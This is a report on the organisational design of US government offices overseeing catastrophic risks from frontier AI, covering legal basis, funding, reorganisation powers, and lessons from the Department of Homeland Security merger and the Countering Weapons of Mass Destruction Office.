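# Organisational design of government offices overseeing frontier AI catastrophic risks

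## Why catastrophic-risk work is scattered, and what it takes to create an office

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for the US Congress, describe them as the most advanced of the models that developers train on large datasets and then put to many uses. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them and by the developer's revenue. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, for example from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. Some statutes include a number of deaths or a sum of money in their definitions, and these figures differ.

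No US law makes one body responsible for preventing catastrophic harm from AI. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), the country has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and state laws and presidential orders fill the gap. Agencies therefore work on AI hazards under their existing powers. The Commerce Department controls exports, so it controls exports of models. The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so they employ the people who can judge whether a chatbot's answer about them is dangerous. The work is scattered mostly because a general-purpose model touches on all of these subjects at once.

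| Piece of the work | Who holds it | What they do on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | CAISI, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Department | Unclassified evaluations, under voluntary agreements with developers |
| Export control | Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Restricts foreign access to products, including models |
| Classified weapons-related testing | National laboratories, Energy Department | Supply the secret nuclear and other weapons knowledge that such tests need |
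| Cyber defence, civilian | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Department of Homeland Security | Issues binding directives to civilian agencies; helps hospitals, banks and utilities |
| Cyber defence, military and intelligence | National Security Agency (NSA), Defense Department | Decides which models have cyber abilities that call for special handling |
| Policy | White House offices, including the National Cyber Director | Advise the president and align the agencies |

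CAISI is the government's AI testing centre. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after President Donald Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The underlying statutory definition did not change, according to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov*. The centre leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. For classified work, it must work with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies.

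Responsibility for a single task can be split among several agencies. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a voluntary framework jointly. The framework lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before they release it to other trusted partners. The three agencies must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of NIST. NIST therefore has only a consultative role, although it is the parent body of the government's own model testers. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order does not deal with AI governance outside cybersecurity, which leaves biological, chemical and nuclear misuse to other arrangements.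 According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and kept them in place until 30 June. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the affected model days before it went offline, and that the results had little influence. The outcome depended on a contest among White House staff, the Treasury Secretary, business leaders and, to a lesser extent, the Commerce Secretary. Export law was also poorly suited to the purpose. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the control category meant for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was to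 come from a Biden-era rule, which Commerce's export bureau had rescinded in May 2025.

### Five points of comparison

Offices meant to bring this work together can have similar names but differ in their legal basis, leadership, funding, powers, and the staff and duties they took over from elsewhere.

An office's legal basis may be a statute, a president's order or a department head's decision. It mainly affects how long the office lasts and who can control it. The political scientist David Lewis found in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) that agencies presidents create by executive action have less protection from presidential control than those Congress creates. CAISI has no statute of its own, and Transformer reports that the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June 2026.

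The method of appointing an office's head determines whom that person has to please. A president may need the Senate's consent, choose alone, or leave the choice to a department head. A statute can set qualifications or a fixed term. Without such rules, a head's tenure can be very short. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the head of NIST was filling in that November, and that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics of that arrangement fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, and both could be right.

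An office can have strong powers over companies and none over other agencies, or the reverse. It may be able to demand documents from companies, test their models, fine them or block a release, or it may only be able to ask for their cooperation. It may be able to command other agencies, or it may be a coordinator, which must align their work without controlling their staff or budgets. CISA, for instance, can set binding security requirements for civilian agencies' own systems, but under the June order it can't make a developer hand over a model.

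An announcement that a programme has "moved" to an office may refer to its staff, contracts, budget or legal duties, so it is easy to overstate what the office has taken on. A full transfer of functions moves all four. Many reorganisations move the daily work but leave the legal duty with the original agency, which gives two agencies a claim on the same decision.

### Authorisation, appropriation and fees

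In US law, an authorisation permits a programme to exist and caps what may be spent on it, but does not supply the money. A separate law, called an appropriation, does that, normally for one year. Newspaper reports of a "$100 million office" can obscure this distinction.

Suppose Congress creates a Model Hazards Office and authorises $60 million a year for three years. The authorisation alone gives the office no money to spend. In the first year Congress appropriates $25 million, so the office can spend only that much. In the second year Congress appropriates nothing, so the office still exists in law but cannot pay anyone. In the third year an appropriations bill provides $70 million, and a member of the House may object that this exceeds the authorised ceiling by $10 million.

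Fees are a third source of funding. If the statute lets the same office charge eight developers $2 million each, the office collects $16 million. If Congress has let the office keep and spend its fees, the first-year budget rises from $25 million to $41 million; if not, the $16 million goes into the Treasury's general account. Congress may also cap fee spending each year in the appropriations law, as it does with the fees that drug makers pay to the Food and Drug Administration. Fees can spare an office some of the yearly contest for money, but they make it depend on the companies it oversees.

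CAISI's finances in 2026 follow the same pattern. Transformer reports an appropriation of $10 million, plus a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund spread over two years, or about $15 million for the year. A discussion draft in the House, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million. A narrower bill went no higher than $20 million because a procedural rule kept it under a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. CAISI has not received either amount. A president cannot get around the need for appropriations by executive order. Trump made Executive Order 14409 subject to the availability of appropriations and told his budget office to look for existing grant programmes with relevant money to spare.

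### What a president, a department head and Congress can each reorganise

A president "may create, reorganize, or abolish an office that he established", according to the Heritage Foundation's *The President's Reorganization Authority*, but he may not restructure the executive branch in violation of an act of Congress. Trump could therefore set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in October 2026 without anyone else's approval. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to deliver recommendations, and that Representative Lori Trahan criticised it for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. A president cannot give himself new powers over companies, so a mandatory permit for AI models would need an existing or new statute. Just Security expected the courts to stop any attempt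 without plausible statutory backing.

Department heads can move a lot of daily work between departments by agreement. The best current example is the Education Department. *New GOP Bills Would Permanently Shift Ed. Dept. Programs to Other Agencies* (Klein, 2026) counts 14 agreements that shift at least 148 of its programmes and functions to six other departments, though the Secretary of Education keeps the final say over all of them. The receiving departments handle grant management and technical assistance, while the Education Department keeps statutory responsibility, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Bipartisan House bill aims to stop outsourcing of some Education Department offices*. In July 2026, House Republicans introduced ten bills to make many of the moves permanent and transfer the authority too. Members of both parties have backed bills to block some of the moves. Similar agreements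 could put CAISI's testers, NSA analysts and Energy Department scientists in one building within months, but each group would still answer to its own department for its legal duties.

Only Congress can move those duties permanently. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Reorganization* lists statutes and appropriations as Congress's tools for reorganization, and redelegating authorities as one of the president's.

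Between 1932 and 1984 Congress repeatedly gave presidents temporary power to submit reorganisation plans, and under most versions a plan took effect unless Congress objected. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) counts more than 100 plans. Many were minor, but presidents also used plans to create the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1978. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not block executive action by a resolution that never went to the president for signature. Congress rewrote the procedure in 1984 so that a plan needed the approval of both chambers and the president's signature, on a fast timetable. That version expired after about two months, and no president used it.

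Attempts to revive the power have failed since. George W. Bush asked for it after the attacks of September 2001, and the House passed a modified version for intelligence agencies in 2004, but negotiators with the Senate removed it. Barack Obama asked in 2012, with a plan to merge six business and trade agencies. The latest attempt, the *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*, reached the House calendar on 27 January 2026. In June, the tracker Congress Docket's *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* (2025) still showed that as the last action, with no floor vote. The bill would be of limited use to anyone planning an AI office, because it would revive the power only until 31 December 2026 and would forbid any plan that increases the total number of federal workers or total spending. A president could use it to merge existing AI teams, but could enlarge them only by cutting elsewhere.

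### The case for merging and the case against

The first argument for a single office is accountability. Developers made a series of safety commitments to the government in 2026, but according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, nobody can tell which agency is responsible for checking whether they keep them. If one office were responsible, Congress would know to summon its head.

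Gaps between agencies are a related worry. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that organisations which plan separately duplicate work, write incompatible procedures and leave some risks uncovered. One of its examples is a cyberattack that spreads into the biosafety systems of research laboratories, which a cyber agency and a health agency could both miss even if each had a sound plan. The paper proposes a public registry rather than a merger. Agencies, AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators would file their planned responses in advance so that a central authority could find the gaps. Most of these actors are private, so reorganising government departments would not bring them under one authority. The gaps are therefore a reason to have someone who can see all the plans, and who may or may not need to control the organisations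 involved.

Pooling experts is harder without a single office. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and CAISI, the NSA and the Department of Energy laboratories all need them. A tester who is cleared to see classified weapons data and also knows the developers' engineers is more useful than two specialists who cannot share what they know.

However, the move itself can be disruptive. In the early 1980s Congress's audit office, GAO, found that reorganisations without early planning caused startup problems that distracted officials from their new missions during the critical first year. Losing a year is serious for frontier AI because several generations of models can appear in that time. There also tends to be little planning when a merger becomes politically possible. At a 2012 Senate hearing recounted by the Congressional Research Service, an Obama administration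 witness said the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress approved in 2002, had come together only because of a crisis. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer much the same about AI in 2026, describing long lulls followed by bursts of legislation after a scare.

Amy Zegart gives a further reason for caution in *Flawed by Design* (1999), a study of how the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council began. She argues that existing agencies bargain to protect their turf when a new one takes shape, and that the resulting defects last for decades. Anyone creating an AI office in a hurry would have to negotiate with Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, which all have turf to protect.

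Merging also removes second opinions. Anne Joseph O'Connell's *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006) weighed unification against redundancy among the intelligence agencies and treated overlap as having benefits as well as drawbacks, since one agency may catch what another misses. In AI testing, for example, Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. Those documents include only what the companies chose to publish, so they don't prove that CAISI missed anything, but they do suggest that a second tester is worth having. A merger also increases the risk from political pressure, because if the White House can silence the only office, no rival agency is left to publish.

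Agencies' existing duties can also compete with AI work. Some lawmakers want CAISI out of Commerce because that department exists to promote economic growth, and they have discussed Energy, Defense and State as alternatives. But each of those also has an older mission, and a small AI unit could lose out to it in every budget round. Creating a new AI office can also weaken an agency's existing work. Trump's June order relies on CISA to get cyber tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. If a new office took CISA's best AI specialists, CISA would have fewer people to help those institutions.

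## The Department of Homeland Security, 2002: merging 22 agencies

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began work in 2003 with 22 agencies and about 170,000 staff. The agencies included the Customs Service from the Treasury, the Coast Guard from the Transportation Department, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had been independent. It was the largest US government reorganisation since the creation of the Defense Department half a century earlier. Auditors and scholars have followed the results for more than twenty years, and much of their debate is about whether agencies keep up their older duties after taking on a new mission.

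### From White House coordinator to department

The idea of a merger predated the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HSA@20 Episode Companion* (2023), in December 2000 one advisory commission called for a White House office with a Senate-confirmed director. Another, the Hart-Rudman Commission, proposed a National Homeland Security Agency two months later. A House bill based on that proposal would have combined FEMA, the Coast Guard, Customs, the Border Patrol and a few small offices that protected infrastructure.

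President George W. Bush first appointed a coordinator, the former Pennsylvania governor Tom Ridge, to lead a new Office of Homeland Security in the White House. The order creating the office, which Bush signed on 8 October 2001, gave it the task of writing a national strategy but did not transfer any agencies to it. According to the Wilson Center, the administration defended this arrangement by saying that Ridge saw the president three or more times a day and could bypass both the bureaucracy and Congress. Mitch Daniels, the budget director, said that making Ridge answer to Congress would put the war on terrorism in the hands of "a committee of 535 people".

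Bush dropped his opposition to a new department on 6 June 2002. *Stunted Growth* (Fronczak, 2013), a thesis on the department's early years, explains that a coalition in Congress favoured a department by then, and the White House expected to lose a fight over it. A handful of officials under the White House chief of staff drew up the plan in secret. They judged it politically impossible to move some organisations, such as the FBI and the National Guard, so their view of what was politically feasible partly determined the department's boundaries.

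The House took just over a month to consider the bill. Members introduced it on 24 June, nine committees had until 12 July to comment, and the full House voted on 26 July. One of those committees, Transportation and Infrastructure, voted to keep the Coast Guard out of the department because most of the Coast Guard's work at sea had nothing to do with homeland security, but it was included anyway.

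The Senate took four months longer, mainly because of a dispute over personnel rules. Bush wanted to set pay, discipline and hiring rules outside ordinary civil service law, and to be able to exclude staff from union bargaining on national security grounds. Most Senate Democrats wanted to limit that power. Supporters of the bill lacked the votes to end debate before the November midterm elections, in which Republicans gained seats. The Senate then passed a version close to what Bush wanted, and he signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November 2002. Unions sued over the labour rules the department later wrote under the act, and courts blocked central parts of them.

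The act took effect 60 days after Bush signed it and began a 12-month transition period, under the U.S. Code's *Subchapter XII—Transition*. Bush had 60 days to send Congress a reorganisation plan and sent one the day he signed the act. The law allowed duties, staff, records and unspent money to move on different dates, but most of the agencies moved together on 1 March 2003.

Most of the 22 agencies transferred all their functions to the new department. However, the Treasury kept much of the authority over customs revenue, and the Agriculture Department gave up its border inspectors but kept much of the service they came from.

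The new secretary, a Senate-confirmed cabinet member, could command the agencies inside the department but had little control over those outside it. Fronczak found that the 2010 budget still spread $70 billion for homeland security across 32 agencies. The department could only persuade or negotiate in many of its dealings with states, cities and companies.

### Section 872 and its limits

Congress expected the first organisation chart to need changes. Section 872 of the act therefore lets the secretary move functions among the department's officers and create, combine, alter or close its units. The secretary must first give the relevant congressional committees 60 days' notice, with reasons, but does not need their approval.

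The main limit, set by the U.S. Code's *Reorganization* section, is that a secretary acting by notice may not abolish any agency, unit, programme or function that a statute established or requires the department to maintain. During the transition, the president could also reorganise through a plan of his own, under which only what the Homeland Security Act itself had established was protected from abolition.

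Barring the secretary from abolishing an office does not fully protect it. Suppose a statute creates an office to study chemical attacks. The secretary cannot close it, but the Congressional Research Service notes that most of the other powers in section 872 carry no explicit bar on changing arrangements that Congress has made. The secretary might therefore move the office's laboratory and most of its work to another unit, leaving it with a name and a director but little to do. To last, an office inside the department, such as its weapons office, needs statutory protection for its functions as well as its existence.

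Congress limited the department's power to reorganise three of the agencies. It required the department to keep the Coast Guard and the Secret Service as distinct entities, and it restricted transfers of the Coast Guard's assets and duties. In 2006 it exempted FEMA from section 872, which lets the secretary reorganise the department.

Secretaries used their power under section 872 nine times, most extensively in a reorganisation of 2005 and 2006 called the Second Stage Review. Congress then began to block the power through the budget, though it left the power in the statute. A 2007 spending law barred the department from using money to carry out section 872, and Congress has repeated the bar almost every year since. It left the bar out for 2017, and for 2022 it made an exception for a new Office of Health Security.

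### What GAO found

GAO, Congress's audit office, doubted from the start that the merger would go smoothly. In January 2003 it put the department on its high-risk list, which covers government operations that are especially vulnerable to waste and mismanagement or in need of transformation. It cited the complexity of the merger and the problems that many of the agencies already had.

The department made some administrative savings early. Government Executive (2005) reported that it had cut 22 human resources offices to seven, 19 financial service centres to eight and 27 bank card programmes to three. But according to UPI (2007), GAO found in 2007 that the department still had no comprehensive integration strategy with goals, a timeline and a dedicated team. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security*, from the same year, warned that successful transformations of large organisations can take at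 least five to seven years, even when less strenuous than this one. That would have put completion between 2008 and 2010 at the earliest.

The department missed those dates by a wide margin. In 2023 GAO recognised substantial progress and narrowed the high-risk listing to information technology and financial management. The department was still on the list for its management functions in July 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the secretary. The letter counts 507 open recommendations, but it also reports that the department carried out 86% of GAO's recommendations from five years earlier, compared with 77% across the government. The department has therefore been slow to finish but not unusually resistant to advice.

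Accounting has caused some of the longest delays. GAO's *Financial Management Systems* (2026) describes two failed attempts to build a single financial system for the department, from 2004 to 2006 and from 2007 to 2011. In fiscal year 2014 the department gave up on a central system and began to modernise its agencies' systems separately. By August 2024 it expected modernising FEMA's alone to cost $853 million. *Department of Homeland Security* (Currie, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that auditors had approved the department's accounts for 12 years running but in that time had never given a clean opinion on the controls behind them. The department hopes to receive one by November 2029, nearly 27 years after the act.

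DHS also did poorly in staff surveys. The Partnership for Public Service ranked it last among large agencies year after year in the 2010s in its list of the best places to work in the federal government. The merger may have contributed, but the rankings do not isolate its effect, and airport screening and border duty would probably score badly in any department.

Integration can also be reversed. According to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), DHS dissolved a key office in October 2025 that oversaw its purchases, while some of the department's programmes lost up to a fifth of their staff.

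### "Crisis Bureaucracy" and the older duties

In the best-known critique of the merger, *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006), Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast attribute these troubles partly to the merger's design. They ask why Bush changed his mind about creating a department and then proposed a much bigger one than anyone else had. They accept that he did not want to lose a major legislative battle, but argue that he also wanted to weaken domestic regulation without having to say so.

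Each agency arrived with older duties, which the article calls legacy mandates. Congress and the president added security work and judged the department's leaders mainly on that, while Bush pledged that the reorganisation would not raise total spending. Such an agency has to take time and money from other work, most likely from its older duties. The public would hardly notice, because a crisis had drawn its attention elsewhere.

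Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence of motive is circumstantial. The White House pressed for the largest possible department, although some of its own aides saw security risks in the merger. It was also willing to consider adding the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, which Cohen and colleagues think makes little sense unless the aim went beyond security. They leave it to historians to determine how far Bush and his advisers planned the effect. Their account of the squeeze does not depend on the motive, since an agency given more duties and no more money faces the same choice either way.

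Most of the numbers concern the Coast Guard, which guards ports but also enforces fishing law, inspects ships and responds to oil spills. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007) extended the argument with figures for the use of Coast Guard boats, cutters and aircraft. GAO and the DHS Office of Inspector General measured many of the same activities.

| Measure | Change | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
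| Hours on marine environmental protection | Down 64% | Year to March 2003, against pre-attack levels | Cuéllar |
| Hours on marine safety | Down 43% | Same | Cuéllar |
| Hours on illegal drug interdiction | Down 44% | Fiscal year 2003, against pre-attack levels | GAO |
| Hours on non-security missions, leaving out marine safety and environmental protection | Within 3% of pre-attack levels | Fiscal year 2005 | Inspector General |
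| Spending on environmental protection | From over $250 million to under $150 million | 2001 to 2005 | Cuéllar |

The timing suggests that the merger did not cause the steep fall in environmental and safety hours. The hours fell over the year ending in March 2003, the month the Coast Guard changed departments, and Cuéllar acknowledges that the fall began before the move. The obvious cause is the port patrols and ship escorts that the Coast Guard took on within days of the attacks, when it was still part of the Transportation Department. Drug interdiction also fell sharply, even though the Homeland Security Act counts it as a security mission, so the new work displaced more than regulation.

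Cuéllar reports that the Coast Guard's hours on security work of all kinds rose 1,200% by 2005, which is certainly wrong. By his own account, security missions already took 38% of its hours before the attacks, so a rise that large would have required almost five times its previous total hours. GAO's 2004 review found that total use of boats, cutters and aircraft had risen by almost 40%. Its chart of individual programmes suggests that the 1,200% figure applies only to port and coastal security.

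Defenders of the merger can point to the recovery in the Coast Guard's non-security work. The inspector general's review for 2005, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2006), found that non-security hours had risen every year after a drop in 2002, and that the Coast Guard met 22 of its 28 measurable goals for its older duties. GAO had reported in 2004 that results in most programmes held steady or improved even where hours had fallen.

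Cuéllar replies that the inspector general left out marine safety and environmental protection, where the declines had been steepest. He also objects to some of the goals. The Coast Guard measured its protection of fisheries by the share of boarded fishing boats that obeyed the rules, so if it boarded fewer boats, the others could break the rules without lowering the score.

Cuéllar's second objection is strong, but his first also weakens his own case. The inspector general omitted those two missions on the grounds that they depend mostly on people and make little use of ships or aircraft. If that is right, a 64% fall in ship and aircraft hours is a poor measure of how much environmental work the Coast Guard was doing. Cuéllar doubts this explanation because inspectors have to reach vessels somehow.

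Spending and rule-making are better evidence for him. Environmental spending was still down two years after the merger. Before moving into DHS, the Coast Guard had issued about one economically significant safety or environmental rule a year, but it issued none in its first four years there. It postponed a set of oil spill rules, citing its counter-terrorism workload.

Broader comparisons of the department's budget are inconclusive. Cuéllar reports that the share of its resources going to non-security work fell from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006. Kahan (2013), in *The Two Faces of DHS*, reports that the share stayed between about a quarter and a third for a decade. Both used the department's own figures, but the department had no agreed definition of homeland security. For instance, it classed the whole budget of its immigration service as non-security, and counted twice as much of FEMA's budget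 under non-security as under security. Kahan, unlike Cuéllar, worries that the older duties could crowd out counter-terrorism when budgets are tight, rather than the reverse.

Supporters of the merger also doubted that the Coast Guard had been better off before. The Heritage Foundation's *Where to Place the U.S. Coast Guard For Success* reports that the service had ageing ships and had needed seven emergency appropriations in ten years, and quotes a House appropriator who called it an orphan in the Transportation Department. Heritage wanted one official to oversee the Coast Guard, customs and airport security so that they would work together, and it criticised Senate amendments requiring the Coast Guard to report directly to the secretary. The amendments' supporters won, and the Coast Guard kept its direct line to the secretary.

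The figures show that the Coast Guard had fewer resources for its older work because it took on new duties without enough new money. They are weaker evidence that the move into DHS caused this, though the move probably made the lower environmental spending harder to reverse.

### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, and FEMA's slow response became the most damaging evidence against the merger. In 2002, The Nation's *Bush's New Dept* had already asked how an agency that spent most of its resources on floods and hurricanes would fare in a department built around terrorism. Cuéllar, drawing on "Crisis Bureaucracy", says that FEMA's base budget was eroding before the storm. Six weeks before Katrina, the secretary also announced plans, in the Second Stage Review, to take preparedness work away from FEMA.

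The Coast Guard, though also part of DHS, performed well after Hurricane Katrina, rescuing nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans. It had entered the department with its own boats, aircraft and chain of command, and the statute kept it intact. FEMA works largely through other agencies, states and contractors, so it suffers more when a reorganisation disrupts those relationships.

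Comparing two agencies in one storm cannot prove that explanation. FEMA also had inexperienced leaders, and congressional investigators found failures at every level of government. Congress still treated the structure as part of the problem. Its 2006 reform law returned preparedness work to FEMA and exempted the agency from section 872, but left it inside the department.

### Congress did not merge its own committees

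The executive branch combined 22 agencies into one department, but most of the congressional committees that had overseen them kept their jurisdiction. The 9/11 Commission found that the department's leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. In July 2004 it recommended that each chamber choose one permanent committee as the department's principal overseer.

Congress followed the recommendation mostly in name. In October 2004 the Senate added homeland security to the title and duties of its Governmental Affairs Committee, but the Commerce Committee kept jurisdiction over the Coast Guard and airport security, and the Judiciary Committee kept immigration. The House made its temporary homeland security committee permanent in January 2005, but its older committees kept jurisdiction over large parts of the department, including the Coast Guard and immigration.

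By 2013 the count had, if anything, grown. Fronczak gives a figure of more than 100 committees, which must include subcommittees, and notes the complaint that DHS spends far more effort than other agencies preparing for Congress and answering its questions. A more recent law requires the department to brief six full committees on the work of one internal council. Neither chamber has fully adopted the commission's design. Cohen and colleagues stress how hard senior legislators work to guard their committees' jurisdiction, which was also at stake in the 2026 dispute over an AI committee.

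Fragmented oversight may have had the benefit of reducing political influence on disaster spending. *The Political Economy of FEMA*, a study of the period between the merger and Katrina, found that disaster spending was no longer higher in states whose members sat on FEMA's oversight committees. The Mercatus Center, which published the study, attributes the change to the extra layers of overlapping oversight, which left members of any one committee with less power to steer money home. The study covers a short period, and states that mattered to the president still received more disaster declarations.

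Congress did consolidate control of the department's budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026), the department's appropriations bill is the only one of the twelve annual bills that funds a single agency exclusively and in full. One subcommittee in each chamber can therefore weigh spending on border patrols against spending on disaster relief and cyber defence.

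The disadvantage is that a fight over one part of the department can delay money for the rest. FEMA, the Coast Guard and CISA (the civilian cyber agency) depended on the 2026 funding bill, which Congress did not enact until 30 April, seven months into the fiscal year. The final version left out annual funding for the Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Removing the Border Patrol money helped get the bill through the Senate.

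## The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, 2005 to 2026

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (the CWMD Office), a small unit inside DHS, is a closer precedent for an AI office than DHS as a whole. It brought specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical attacks into one organisation in December 2017. In October 2023 it had more than 230 employees, 400 contractors and an annual budget of $400 million, according to Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023). Congress dispersed the office in April 2026.

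### The nuclear office and the health office

The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office was the older of the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office's two main predecessors. President George W. Bush created it by directive in April 2005. Congress established it in law in October 2006, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* subchapter. It became the main federal body working to stop nuclear and radiological attacks inside the country.

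GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) describes the nuclear office's work. The office worked with the FBI and the Defense and Energy Departments on nuclear forensics, which means identifying nuclear material and tracing where it came from. From fiscal year 2007 it ran the Securing the Cities programme, which paid for radiation detectors and training for state and local agencies. It also assessed nuclear threats and looked for gaps in the country's defences, under a framework called the Global Nuclear Detection Architecture.

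It spent much of its money on equipment for other agencies. The largest items were radiation portal monitors, which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operates at ports and land crossings to measure radiation from passing trucks and containers. When a truck or container sets off an alarm, a CBP officer inspects it separately with a handheld device that can identify the source. Many alarms come from consumer goods that contain natural radioactive material, so the officer has to rule those out before the cargo can leave. The nuclear office chose and bought the monitors, but CBP's officers had to deal with the false alarms.

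The other predecessor, the Office of Health Affairs, led the department's work on biological and chemical attacks. It ran BioWatch, a network of air samplers that began in 2003 and covers more than 30 places. It also ran the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, where 14 federal partners pool information about threats to human, animal, plant and environmental health. From 2010 to 2015 it helped five communities plan for a large chemical release.

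### The secretary's merger of December 2017

DHS had planned to combine this work for some years. GAO reviewed the plans in 2016 and advised the department to follow established practice for mergers, such as consulting the people affected. According to GAO, the department agreed, asked employees for their views and formed a team to lead the merger. The merger therefore had more preparation than the creation of DHS in 2002.

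The department used its section 872 power, which the 2017 spending law had not blocked. It notified Congress on 6 October 2017, and the new office began work 60 days later, on 5 December.

The new office took in all of the nuclear office and most of the health office. It also took in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear policy staff from the department's Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans, and parts of the department's Office of Operations Coordination. For fiscal year 2018, DHS had requested about $330 million for the nuclear office and $111 million for the health office. By 2021 the merged office had an appropriation of about $402 million. The comparison is inexact because the 2018 figures are requests and some health work had gone elsewhere, but the merger did not bring a large increase in money.

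The secretary could not complete the reorganisation alone, because the nuclear office had been in statute since 2006 and only Congress could abolish it. For about a year, the office still existed in law while its staff worked for a different organisation.

### What Congress enacted in 2018

The U.S. Congress passed the *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2018*, which became law on 21 December 2018. The act transferred "all functions, personnel, budget authority, and assets" of the nuclear office and most of those of the health office to the CWMD Office, and abolished both predecessors.

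Some work stayed outside the new office. The health office's responsibility for DHS employees' health went to the department's Management Directorate. The Science and Technology Directorate remained a separate research organisation, and Congress asked for reports on how it would coordinate with the new office. Another clause protected FEMA from losing any asset, function or mission to the new office, a sensible precaution after Hurricane Katrina.

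An assistant secretary, appointed by the president without Senate confirmation, headed the office. The act set no qualifications or fixed term for this post, but it required the office's chief medical officer, also a presidential appointee, to be a licensed physician. The assistant secretary became the DHS secretary's principal adviser on weapons of mass destruction and on coordinating the department's work against them.

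Congress gave the assistant secretary no authority over other DHS agencies or other departments. The act stated that the new powers did not reduce any other official's authority over those bodies' staff, money or assets. If the office wanted CBP to use a detector differently, for instance, it had to persuade CBP or ask the secretary to intervene. The secretary could ask Defense, Energy, State and other departments to lend experts to the office, with reimbursement, but the departments could refuse.

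The office had its own money to spend on equipment, research and grants, which gave it some leverage. A police department that wanted free radiation detectors had a good reason to follow the office's advice on using them. The act extended the nuclear office's powers over hiring, testing, contracts and grants to chemical and biological work, but gave the office no power to regulate companies.

The act also added duties:

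- The office had to write a strategy and policy for the whole department on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and a plan within a year to integrate its programmes with the department's others.
- Securing the Cities became a statutory programme. The secretary had to write an implementation plan with performance measures within a year and report on the results a year after that, and GAO then had to review both.
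- The secretary had to give Congress an annual report on all the department's work in this field, including any savings from the merger.

Finally, the act included a sunset clause that would terminate the office on 21 December 2023, five years after the act became law, unless Congress extended it.

### Nuclear risk assessment lapsed

The first serious complaints were about nuclear work, the core of the larger predecessor. In 2019 the Los Angeles Times interviewed more than 30 current and former DHS employees and contractors, and reported that the department had quietly dismantled or cut back several counterterrorism programmes. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that the leaders of both parties on the congressional homeland security committees wrote to the department about it because they feared the office was struggling with its mission.

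The assessment of nuclear risks was one of the functions that lapsed. Walker (2021) writes in *Examining the DHS Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, an account of a House hearing that July, that the office had disbanded its risk assessments. Gary Rasicot, the office's acting head, confirmed the lapse in Defense Daily's *After Lapse, DHS Office Renewing Focus On Nuke Detection Architecture*, and said he was restoring the work and wanted to expand it. GAO's 2022 review found that the office generally still performed its predecessors' functions but had not continued key work on finding gaps in the country's defences.

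A merged office can easily neglect this kind of work because few people outside the office notice if nobody updates a risk assessment, whereas a police force notices at once if its detectors do not arrive. The effect appears later, when the office has to decide what to buy and no longer knows which gap is most dangerous. We would expect something similar from Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast's account of legacy mandates, although here the neglected duty was itself a security duty. The evidence does not show how much of the lapse came from the merger and how much from the choices of the office's first leaders.

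### Detectors that arrived late or not at all

The office inherited a programme to replace the portal monitors at busy ports. GAO found in 2022 that the new monitors would arrive late and might not meet CBP's needs. A central aim was to reduce nuisance alarms, which harmless goods set off, but CBP officials said the new monitors had produced more of them in tests than planned. GAO recommended that the office work with CBP to rethink the purchase, and DHS agreed.

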